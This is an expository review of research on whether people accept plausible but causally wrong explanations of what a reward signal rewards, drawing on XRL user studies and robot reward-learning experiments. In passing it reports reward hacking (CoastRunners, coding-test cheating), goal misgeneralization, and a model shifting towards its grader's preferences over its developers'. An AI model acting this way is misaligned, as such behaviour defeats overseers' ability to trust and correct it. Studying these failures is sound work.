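# Do people accept explanations of a reward signal that are plausible but causally wrong?

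## What an explanation of a reward signal claims, and what would make it true

Many AI systems are trained to increase a reward signal, a score that some process gives to their outputs or actions. Programs that play video games learn this way, as do the language models behind chatbots in the later stages of their training. The score doesn't come with a reason, so people who want to know why a system behaves as it does have to infer the reason from the system's behaviour, the designers' plans or the system's own account of itself. Their explanation may convince everyone who hears it and still be wrong about what raised the score, and developers who believe it may then fix the wrong thing.

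Researchers have seldom studied directly whether people accept explanations of a reward signal that are plausible but causally wrong. Most of the evidence comes from related experiments on how people judge explanations of a model's decision or of the world in general. How far that evidence applies here depends on what an explanation of a reward signal claims.

### How a score trains a system

In each round of training, the system produces an output, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and a scoring process gives it a number. An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal weights slightly so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Over many rounds, these small adjustments add up to new behavior.

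The number can come from a reward function, which is a written rule that anyone with access to it can read, such as +1 for each dot eaten in a maze game. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the company DeepSeek, describes a language model's reward function, which has two parts of equal weight. One checks whether the answer is correct, by looking at a final answer in a fixed format or by running a program through a compiler. The other checks the formatting.

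Nobody can write down a comparable rule for a good poem or a tactful reply. Developers then use a reward model, a trained network that computes the score by imitating human judgements of answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic recipe: train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, then have the language model write new answers and train it on the scores that the reward model gives. The most common reward models, Lambert explains, rest on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If the network gives answer A the score s(A) and answer B the score s(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

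1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the answers people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. Only the difference between scores affects the predictions, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged. More important for explaining a score, the comparisons record which answer people chose but not why, so any property that tends to go with being chosen can end up raising the score.

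DeepSeek has used both methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to score maths and coding problems with checkable answers, and a reward model to score creative writing. For DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tasks, the developers used no trained reward models because they had found them open to "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score in ways nobody wanted. A written rule is easier to explain, but reading it doesn't fully explain what gets rewarded. A rule that runs a program against test cases rewards passing the tests, which differs from writing correct code when a test contains a mistake.

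### Four claims that pass for one

The explanation "training rewarded X" is ambiguous. It could mean that the designers wanted to reward X, that X in fact raised the score, that training strengthened X as a behaviour, or that the trained system now pursues X.

What a reward signal is meant to reward can differ greatly from what it does reward. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the racing game CoastRunners. The researchers assumed that the game's score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

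| What the claim is about | The answer in the boat race | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers meant to reward | Finishing the race quickly | Asking the designers, or reading their plans |
| What raised the score | Hitting targets | Reading the rule, or changing what the boat does and scoring it again |
| What behaviour training strengthened | Circling in the lagoon with well-timed turns | Comparing the agent before and after training |
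| What the trained agent now pursues | Unknown: the targets, or something that goes with them | Putting the agent where the candidates come apart |

An answer that is right for one row can be wrong for another. Progress towards the finish did not itself earn points, and neither did circling, since a lap of an empty lagoon would have scored nothing. If testers later added buoys in the same colour as the targets but worth no points, and the boat went for them, "It pursues things of that colour" would be true of the trained agent. Yet no designer meant it to do so, and the colour never raised the score. Nor would training have strengthened ramming buoys, because the agent had never met one.

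Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got almost this result in a maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Their better-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward was a coin worth 10 points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

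In CoinRun, the scoring rule matched the designers' intention completely. The explanation that the agent succeeded by pursuing the coin would have been hard to fault until somebody moved the coin. Even then, the agent might have been heading either right or towards the tall wall beside the coin's original position. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right". The fix was more varied training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced the failure, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

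Training can also strengthen behavior other than what earned approval. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and co-authors had a language model write code under a prompt that encouraged cheating, meaning code that fits particular test cases without solving the problem. They discarded the solutions that cheated, then trained models on the rest without the encouraging prompt. GPT-4o cheated more often afterwards, so "only honest solutions counted" correctly described the selection but was a poor guide to its effect on that model. A likely reason is the reasoning that the model had written before each honest answer. In half of these texts it mentioned a test case, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests. However, the experimenters selected examples for the model to imitate, which differs somewhat from training with a reward signal, and GPT-4.1, which cheated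 a lot to begin with, cheated less after the same treatment.

Claims about what a system pursues are the hardest to check, since very different pursuits can produce the same behaviour in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent would do well on this measure if it pursued reward for its own sake, if a high score helped it reach some distant goal, or if it had a well-balanced set of narrow habits. An observer cannot tell from the reward alone which of these has developed.

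Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate some of these possibilities. They trained two copies of one model on different sets of invented documents about its grader, the process that scores it. In one set, the grader favours a certain coding style and the user or developer favours the opposite; the other set reverses these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style it believes its grader favours, its belief about the grader is steering its behaviour. The researchers applied this test to successive stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and found that the model followed the grader's supposed preference more at later stages. Ordinary observation could have missed this change, because a model that follows its developers' wishes may act identically to one that follows its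 grader when the two agree.

A scoring rule is also weak evidence of what its designers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as an observation about the designer's wishes that can be interpreted only in light of the training situations the designer had in mind. In new situations, the same rule may favour something the designer would hate.

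### Convincing, accurate, and right about the cause

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. A faithful explanation of a reward signal accurately describes the process that produced the score. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing ones, but nothing in that training requires them to match what the model did.

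Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. That belief has legal consequences. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge has no motive to check it, as they would if it were obviously poor. The argument rests on an imagined case and depends on the judge taking the explanation as a report of what happened inside the model. A judge who read it as an argument for the prediction, and tested that argument against the case file, would be less likely to be misled.

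The distinction also leads them to a strict rule that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so their approval measures plausibility. The rule is sound for an opaque network, but it still allows a useful experiment. A researcher who wrote the reward function knows what raised the score and can count how often people accept a false account of it.

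Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the distinction to language models that explain themselves. Training on vast amounts of human text and on human feedback makes these models good at sounding reasonable. They argue that demand for user-friendly products pushes models further towards plausibility, perhaps at the expense of faithfulness. They base this argument on incentives and do not measure the size of any loss.

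A stricter standard requires an explanation to be causally valid, meaning that changing only the factor it names changes the reward or the behaviour as the explanation predicts. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) moved towards this standard by redefining faithfulness as an accurate account of causes. The paper considers programs in which one component selects words from a text and another classifies the text using only those words. Researchers had therefore counted the selected words as a faithful explanation.

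In an invented film review, the writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only by its length. The program labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed", but if "Iran" is changed to "Hawaii", the label becomes positive. The component that picks the words had already determined the negative label from "Iran", then passed along "disappointed", a word that people find more acceptable. The highlight accurately shows one step of the process but hides what caused the label.

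Jacovi and Goldberg add that people read human intentions into what they see, and so assume that the program weighed the highlighted word as a person would. They also tested whether highlights can carry information that such a reader would miss. For one type of program judging film reviews, a separate classifier that saw only the positions of the highlighted words recovered the program's verdict 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This does not prove that the program used the pattern in these positions, as they point out, but nothing in its design prevented it from doing so.

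People can make the same mistake about reward models. Suppose a reward model scores answer A higher than answer B, and answer A is longer and contains more accurate detail. One person concludes that the model rewards accurate detail, and another concludes that it rewards length. Both explanations fit this choice, and both would fit a thousand more like it if the more detailed answer were always longer.

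Most people would probably find detail the better explanation because a sensible designer would want to reward it, but what a designer intends to reward may not be what raises the score. If length alone raised the score, padding answer B would raise its score too, and "it rewards accurate detail" would be a rationalization that makes the result look reasonable without naming its cause. To find out, someone has to vary length and detail separately and score the results. Both may raise the score by different amounts, which is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do.

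### What counts as accepting an explanation

Endorsing an explanation means accepting it as true, which researchers can only infer from what people say and do. They may ask people to rate an explanation, have them choose one from several, or observe whether they rely on it when they act. These measures can give different results. People often rate an explanation without seeing an alternative. When they choose between several, they may pick one only because the others are worse. Reliance shows what people do when the outcome matters, but it also depends on how much time they have, how serious a mistake would be, and how much they trust the system regardless of its explanation.

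A participant in a study of the two answers might rate "it rewards accurate detail" six out of seven and "it rewards length" five, then choose detail when made to pick one. If the experimenter then offers her money to write an answer that will score highly, she might pad it. She endorses the detail explanation in her rating and her choice, but by padding her answer she is at least hedging against it.

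An explanation can also lead to good results without being true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness to the reader as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with another invented program, which highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, although the highlights never reflect how the program decided. Something similar can happen with a reward model that responds only to length. A person who believes that it rewards detail will predict its choices correctly as long as the more detailed answers are also longer, and each correct prediction will seem to confirm the belief.

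## Experiments in which people work out what an agent was rewarded for

To count how often people get a reward signal wrong, researchers need to know the right answer. Game-playing agents are convenient for this because the experimenters can write the reward function themselves, and it can fit on one line. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each on a different reward function. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing, a task they call goal identification. "XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to make agents trained by reward easier to understand.

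### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pacman agent

A player of Ms. Pacman moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers wrote four reward functions:

- **Eat dots:** +1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** +1 for each energy pill and +1 for each blue ghost.
- **Survive:** +0.5 for each time step alive.
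- **Lose a life:** −0.5 for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

A sensible player might pursue any of the first three. The researchers added the fourth because people who debug real systems also have to recognise goals that make no sense to them.

Every participant saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each, always choosing from the same four goals, so someone guessing would be right 25% of the time. After each set of questions, participants rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal and how easy it had made the task.

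| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers | Felt understanding (1–5) | Felt ease (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | The agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Next-action description | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
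| Saliency map | The game screen, with the parts that most influenced the next move highlighted | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

People did clearly better than guessing on all four goals only when they watched the training videos. The videos show what the agent does but not why. Even with them, people got nearly half of the questions wrong.

With the reward forecast, which describes the reward itself, people identified the agent's goal 34.9% of the time. The "lose a life" agent raised that average considerably. People identified it 50.5% of the time, while accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus sign and remembered the rules could identify it, yet about half of the answers were still wrong.

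Next-action descriptions did well for only one goal, "survive", which people identified 46.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 23% for the other goals. With these descriptions, 72 of the 100 participants got at least one of their four questions right, compared with 67 with saliency maps and about 68 expected if all 100 had guessed.

### How sure people were

Participants also rated their confidence in every answer. The table gives the share of answers that were correct at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets.

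| Confidence | Training video | Reward forecast | Next-action description | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |

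With next-action descriptions, people who were very confident were right only 20.8% of the time (10 of 48 answers), when guessing would give 12 correct answers. This shows that their certainty carried no useful information, though a difference of two answers is too small to show that it made anyone worse.

For the training videos, by contrast, accuracy rose with each step in confidence, apart from the five "very unconfident" answers. People could apparently tell a good answer from a bad one when the explanation was informative, but they were not much less confident when it wasn't. They marked 220 of the 400 answers about next-action descriptions as confident or very confident, compared with 271 for the videos. Across all four kinds of explanation, about 62% of the confident and very confident answers were wrong.

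People's sense of how well they understood was an even poorer guide to their accuracy. They rated their understanding almost as high with next-action descriptions as with the videos (3.50 against 3.56), although they learned much less from the descriptions. The reward forecast had the lowest ratings on every question but the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and most of these overall ratings, and only a weak one between accuracy and confidence. Participants' age, education and knowledge of AI or the game didn't predict their accuracy either, but those who spent longer on the questions did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.325).

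So if a developer chose between explanation tools by asking users which one helped them understand, the developer would have little reason to reject the next-action description. Participants may have been rating how well they understood the description itself, which is easy to follow because it is one sentence about a single move.

### Which wrong goals people chose

Participants' errors favored some goals over others. Each of the four goals was the right answer to 100 of the 400 questions about next-action descriptions, but participants chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people would rather believe the agent was trying to survive or eat dots than to lose lives, though they say this needs further research.

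That account fits only part of the pattern, since the least popular answer was a sensible goal. People may instead have fallen back on the most ordinary aims of the game when they could learn almost nothing from one move. Either way, people's tendency to choose "survive" inflates the 46.5% accuracy for that answer, because people who frequently choose an answer will often be right when it is correct.

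With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People most often thought that the dot-eating agent and the agent trying to survive were hunting ghosts, and that the ghost-hunting agent was trying to survive. For the agent trying to die, the most common answer was "eat dots", with 37 choices out of 100. Towers and colleagues point out that a saliency map works only if people and the network rely on the same parts of the screen for a given goal. A map that highlights a ghost looks the same whether the agent is chasing it or running from it, so the reader has to guess.

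Even with the videos, only 45 of 100 answers about the agent that was trying to die were right. Another 28 said it was after energy pills and ghosts, and 21 said it was trying to survive. Running at ghosts in order to die can look a lot like hunting them.

In an earlier experiment, people had similar trouble with choices they did not expect. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four areas of a map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or a friendly unit was damaged. In the laboratory, 124 people, mostly students and none of them computer science majors, predicted the agent's target at 14 moments in the game. After each prediction, participants saw what the agent did. Depending on their group, they also saw saliency maps, a chart of the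 rewards the agent expected, both or neither.

When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group did better than guessing. At the fourth decision, 77% of participants were wrong. They expected the agent to attack an enemy tank because it was weak or threatened a friendly unit, but the agent attacked a different enemy. Most of those who predicted this correctly were in the groups that saw the expected rewards, and one explained that destroying a fort earns more points than destroying a tank. Participants' predictions did not improve over the 14 decisions, even though they saw the correct answer each time.

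These are predictions of single moves, so they are only indirect evidence about the reward. But they suggest that people might arrive at a wrong explanation of a reward by asking what they would do in the agent's place, a habit that psychologists have studied outside AI.

### Choosing a wrong goal and accepting a false explanation

In the Ms. Pacman experiment, the explanations described the agent's behaviour, its expected rewards or the influences on its next move. Nobody told participants anything false about the reward, and they came up with the wrong goal themselves. The experiment therefore measures how often people misidentify a goal, not how many would have accepted the statement "this agent was rewarded for eating dots" if a researcher had told them so.

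Choosing a wrong goal from a list of four could easily differ from accepting a false explanation from a researcher. A participant who thought none of the four goals fitted still had to choose one, so some of the wrong answers may express no belief at all. Such a participant could have marked the answer "very unconfident", but people did so for only 44 of the 1,600 answers, which suggests that these guesses were uncommon. A researcher's false statement would also carry some authority and come without three alternatives beside it, and both might make people more willing to accept it.

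The study had other weaknesses, several of which Towers and colleagues list. It tested comprehension at the start and before each kind of explanation but didn't check later whether people were still paying attention, and some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. Inattention would pull every score towards 25%, but it can't fully explain the results, since the same 100 people scored 53% with the videos.

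The agents were also imperfect players. An agent trained to eat dots sometimes made moves that a good dot-eater would avoid, so a participant could describe its behaviour accurately and still choose the "wrong" goal. Participants saw only the behaviour that training had produced, which doesn't always show what an agent was rewarded for, as with the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin.

### Showing people the rewards an agent expects

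The chart that Anderson and colleagues used comes closer to the reward than a video does. An agent of this type estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. If the reward comes in several types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each type and add them up:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and each term on the right is the future reward of one type that the agent expects after taking that action. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Researchers call this reward decomposition and usually draw the terms as bars. Few explanations are as faithful as these bars, because they show the same numbers the agent adds up to choose an action.

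Anderson and colleagues asked participants at the end of their session to describe how the agent made decisions, then scored the descriptions. People who had seen the bars scored higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012; a gap this large would be rare if the bars made no difference). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). In comparisons between individual groups, only people who saw both the bars and the saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither.

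The bars also showed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy, which nobody could have learned from watching the game. Some of its moves during training had been random, including attacks on friendly units, and its estimates still reflected those losses after the random moves stopped. Only eight people noticed this "paranoia", as the researchers call it, and all eight had seen the bars.

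People given more information sometimes made worse predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both bars and maps predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the same kind of bars to test whether people could tell how an agent ranked several goals, rather than just which goal it had. They trained agents with rewards that gave these goals different weights, then asked people to compare the goals two at a time and say which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a motorway and 159 judged Pacman agents. Some saw reward bars beside still pictures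 of the game and others saw short videos without bars. The researchers showed either a random sample of scenes or the moments when the agent's choice mattered most.

The bars improved people's judgements in both games. The improvement was clearest for a driving agent called Fast and Furious, which earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. People had trouble with this agent because the first two rewards were close. The success rate was 55% for people who saw bars for the most important moments, 44% for those who saw bars for random moments, 26% for those who saw videos of important moments and 18% for those who saw videos of random moments. Someone guessing would be right about a third of the time, since each comparison had three possible answers.

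Participants who saw the bars did not feel correspondingly better informed. In the driving study, participants reported the same confidence and satisfaction whatever they had seen. In the Pacman study, the bars and the videos of important moments both got average ratings of about 5.3 to 5.4 out of 7, although people who saw the bars were considerably more accurate.

Septon and colleagues also found that the reward function alone does not show what an agent will prioritize. One of their Pacman agents got 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but concentrated on normal pills because the maze is full of them. Another agent was trained with weights of 10 for blue ghosts and 0.1 for normal pills, yet it expected similar future reward from each. The researchers therefore decided which answers were correct by watching several full games and reading the agents'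 estimates of future reward. Their results concern the agents' priorities, and a participant who had read only the reward function could have failed the test.

### Pictures of what would change the agent's move

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) used counterfactual tests as explanations. A counterfactual test changes one factor and checks whether the result changes. Participants saw a scene from Pacman next to an altered version in which the agent would supposedly make a different move. If the agent avoids a pill but heads straight for it once the ghost is removed, the ghost was probably what kept it away.

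The researchers trained three agents. One learned from the game's normal scoring, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. Another was rewarded only for power pills, and the third got 1 point for each step it survived. Participants saw five scenes for each agent and chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point for each agent if they chose the right object and no wrong one. People who saw only the original scenes averaged 0.8 out of 3, compared with about 0.6 for always picking one object at random. People who saw altered pictures from an older method averaged 1.18, and those who saw pictures from the researchers' new method averaged 1.65.

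Some of that gain may come from which participants were excluded. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and dropped anyone who never looked at the altered pictures. This rule could only remove people from the group that had access to those pictures. That group ended with 23 people, while the other kept all 30.

The pictures helped people but did not make them more satisfied. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.77 for people who saw no altered pictures and 3.20 for those who saw the older kind, a significant difference. People who saw the new kind were no more satisfied than those who saw none. Some participants complained about visual glitches.

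This study also contains something close to false explanations, although it was not designed to test them. When the researchers fed altered Pacman scenes back to the agents, the agents made the move named in the caption only 46% to 59% of the time for the new method's pictures, and 20% to 28% of the time for the older method's. If the pictures participants saw were typical, most of those from the older method were causally wrong, because the agent would not have made the move named in the caption.

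The researchers had expected people who saw the older pictures to be misled and score lower than those who saw none, but they scored higher. Perhaps a picture that failed to change the agent's move could still draw attention to the right objects. The experiment shows that flawed explanations need not lead to worse answers, but not how many people accepted them, because it did not check whether participants believed the captions.

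Identifying an agent's goal did not help people use the agent, either. When people were asked which of two agents they would send to score the most points or survive the longest, those who saw altered pictures chose no better than those who didn't. Huber and colleagues point to a common assumption that an agent that survives longer will also score more. In this game, an aggressive agent can outscore a longer-lived one by eating blue ghosts.

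In Towers and colleagues' study and the two Pacman studies from 2022 and 2023, people's ratings of an explanation were a poor guide to how much they had learned from it. Towers and colleagues also read the Pacman studies as agreeing with theirs that people perform poorly while feeling confident. That is too strong, because Huber and colleagues measured satisfaction, not confidence, and many of Septon and colleagues' participants did quite well once they had the bars.

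### Telling people the reward function

If people struggle to infer a reward from behaviour, researchers can tell them what it is, but then need a way to check that they have understood. Sanneman and Shah (2021) proposed four measures of this understanding in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*. They were thinking of robots that learn what a person wants, because someone who can see what the robot has learned wrongly can teach it more efficiently.

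Many reward functions in robotics are weighted sums:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature of the robot's behaviour, such as the distance it drives, and each w is the weight of that feature. For a reward of this form, each of the four measures can give a score between 0 and 1. The last column shows a simple way to calculate each score.

| Measure | What the person does | A simple score |
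|---|---|---|
| Free response | Describes the reward in their own words | Features correctly named ÷ features in the reward |
| Feature selection | Picks the features that matter from a list | Features correctly picked or left out ÷ features in the list |
| Preference choice | Says which of two behaviours earns more | Correct choices ÷ pairs shown |
| Best demonstration | Shows the behaviour they think earns the most | (R(person's) − R(worst)) ÷ (R(best) − R(worst)) |

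The measures can disagree, and how they disagree matters for explanations that are plausible but wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for each parcel it delivers and loses 1 point for each metre it drives. A worker believes that it loses points for the time it takes. If the shorter route is always the faster one, she will choose correctly between any two routes and her own demonstration will earn the highest possible reward, so she will score 1 on both measures.

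Suppose she is then asked to pick the rewarded features from a list of parcels, distance, time and noise. She picks parcels and time. She is right to include parcels and leave out noise, but wrong to include time and leave out distance, so she scores 0.5. Her preference choices would reveal the mistake only if the options included a shorter but slower route, such as one through a crowded aisle. An experimenter who tested only her predictions, on ordinary routes, would conclude that she had understood the reward perfectly.

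Sanneman and Shah proposed an experiment in a 2021 paper and reported the results in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They compared many ways of explaining reward functions with different numbers of features. Giving people the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features. But as the number of features grew, people understood the reward less well and found the task more demanding.

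Full or nearly full information also raised the workload. Abstraction, which describes the reward in terms of a few broader ideas, was the best alternative to direct information. When there were many features, abstraction was associated with a lower workload, and people liked it more.

These experiments gave people true information, and they show that people can learn what a system is rewarded for when someone who knows tells them. They don't show that people can recognise a true account. A participant who reads a list of features and weights can't check it, and might learn a false list just as well. An abstract description such as "it rewards safe driving" is easier to remember than weights for speed, distance and lane position, but it would sound just as good if nearly all of the reward came from lane position.

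Reward models for chatbots are likely to be a harder case than any of these, because nobody has a list of features to give participants.

### Robots that name what they have misunderstood

Two robot studies from 2026 tested whether people make good use of a true explanation. In both, a robot learns a reward function from people, and the explanation names the feature the robot is unsure about. The reward is what the person wants from the robot, and a good explanation should help the person correct the robot's estimate of it.

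Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from a gap in what a robot can learn by example. Imagine someone guiding a robot arm as it carries a mug of coffee across a table. They keep the mug upright but let it pass a laptop at various distances. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were too busy with the mug to think about it. The researchers describe the chance that a person demonstrates the path τ as

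P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁f₁(τ) + β₂θ₂f₂(τ) + …)

where f is a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how much attention they paid to it. If β for the laptop is zero, the laptop's term disappears whatever the value of θ, and the demonstrations say nothing about how much the person cares. The robot's method is to look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and ask about those.

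Twelve people took part in a test with a real robot arm. They all knew the task's four aims, which were to hold the mug level, keep it low over the table, and keep the arm away from both the laptop and any people. They gave new demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first showed the path it rated best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop.

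The researchers then trained the robot on each set of demonstrations and measured how much its preferred paths improved according to the true reward. Naming the feature led to a small improvement of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available paths. The other two conditions made the robot slightly worse, by 0.018 when it only asked and by 0.016 when it first showed its path.

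Much of that benefit depended on how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot could assume that people were attending to it and give their new demonstrations extra weight on that feature. Without this weighting, naming the feature also made results slightly worse (by 0.017). When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

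Participants' reports about their own demonstrations are more relevant to the question of explanations. When the robot named the feature, they overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it. When they had to work out the problem by watching the robot's path, they often picked the wrong feature, even though they knew there were only four aims. Yet five of the twelve participants preferred watching the path, the same number as preferred hearing the feature's name. One who preferred the path said that seeing it made flaws easier to identify and correct.

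An explanation that named the right feature could still mislead people. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants kept the arm as far from the laptop as they could. Others thought the robot was asking them to show a safe working distance, and moved the arm closer than before. They all accepted the explanation but taught the robot different things, because it didn't specify whether more distance was better or worse.

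Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaced the demonstrations with comparisons, which are easier to give. Twelve people watched ten pairs of simulated paths for each task and chose the path they preferred in each pair. In some conditions the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked them to focus on it. The researchers also varied whether the robot started with everything it had learned from the flawed demonstrations or discarded their evidence on the neglected feature.

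Each change alone helped the robot recover the true reward by about the same amount, and the two together helped most. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and it lowered the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The explanation again changed how the robot interpreted people's answers, which it now treated as judgments based on the named feature alone, so better choices by the participants may not account for all of the gain.

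In simulations with an imaginary person who attended only to the named feature, the explanations helped at first but could later hinder the robot's learning. The robot learned quickly about that feature but got no information about how to balance it against the others. One human participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the feature.

In both studies, the explanation always named the right feature, so they don't show whether people would have noticed a wrong one. The first study gives some reason to doubt that they would. After the robot named a feature, participants' demonstrations became more variable on the other features, as if they were paying less attention to those. Participants were following instructions, so this doesn't prove that they believed the explanation. But if the robot had named the laptop when its real problem was keeping clear of people, participants who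 did as it asked would have given it less guidance on keeping clear of people, when it needed more.

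## Experiments that give people false explanations of an AI system

The most direct test of whether people accept false explanations of a reward signal would be to train an agent on a known reward function, tell one group what raised its score, tell another group something plausible but false, and count how many in each group believe what they were told. A brief search found no such published experiment, though one may exist. Sanneman and Shah's *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* reviews user studies in which people predicted an agent's actions, distinguished the best plan from one that was merely adequate, or rated how helpful an explanation was. None of these tasks required them to decide whether the explanation was true.

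Researchers have, however, given people false explanations of other things. Some misdescribe how a system works, for example by hiding that it relies on a defendant's race. Others argue for a false claim about the world, such as a made-up headline. The difference matters for reward signals because people can check a headline against what they already know, but they usually know nothing about how a system works inside.

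### An agent's strategy, with the truth known

The closest existing experiment is about an agent's strategy, not its reward. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated rescue mission in which one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. The researchers wrote the agents' strategies themselves, so they knew which strategy each agent was following. For example, some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first.

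The researchers gave a language model the relevant part of a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that imitates the agent's choices, and had it explain the agent's behavior. They also had it write explanations from only examples of what the agent had done in various situations. With examples alone, the language model tended to assume that the agents were putting rescue first. In a sample of 20 ambiguous moments when the agents were actually exploring first, GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly 18 times with the tree and never with examples alone. Its mistakes were rationalizations that gave the reason a sensible rescuer would have had.

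Zhang and colleagues then tested several kinds of explanation on 29 university students. The students watched part of a mission, predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with the example-based ones, and about 4 times as high as with no explanation. These ratios suggest that people predicted worse with the less accurate, example-based explanations than with none.

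Yet when the students compared the two kinds of explanation side by side, they didn't significantly prefer the more accurate kind. People can evidently prefer a false explanation without believing it. In interviews, some students said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it just as much or more, because it could have been true of a different agent.

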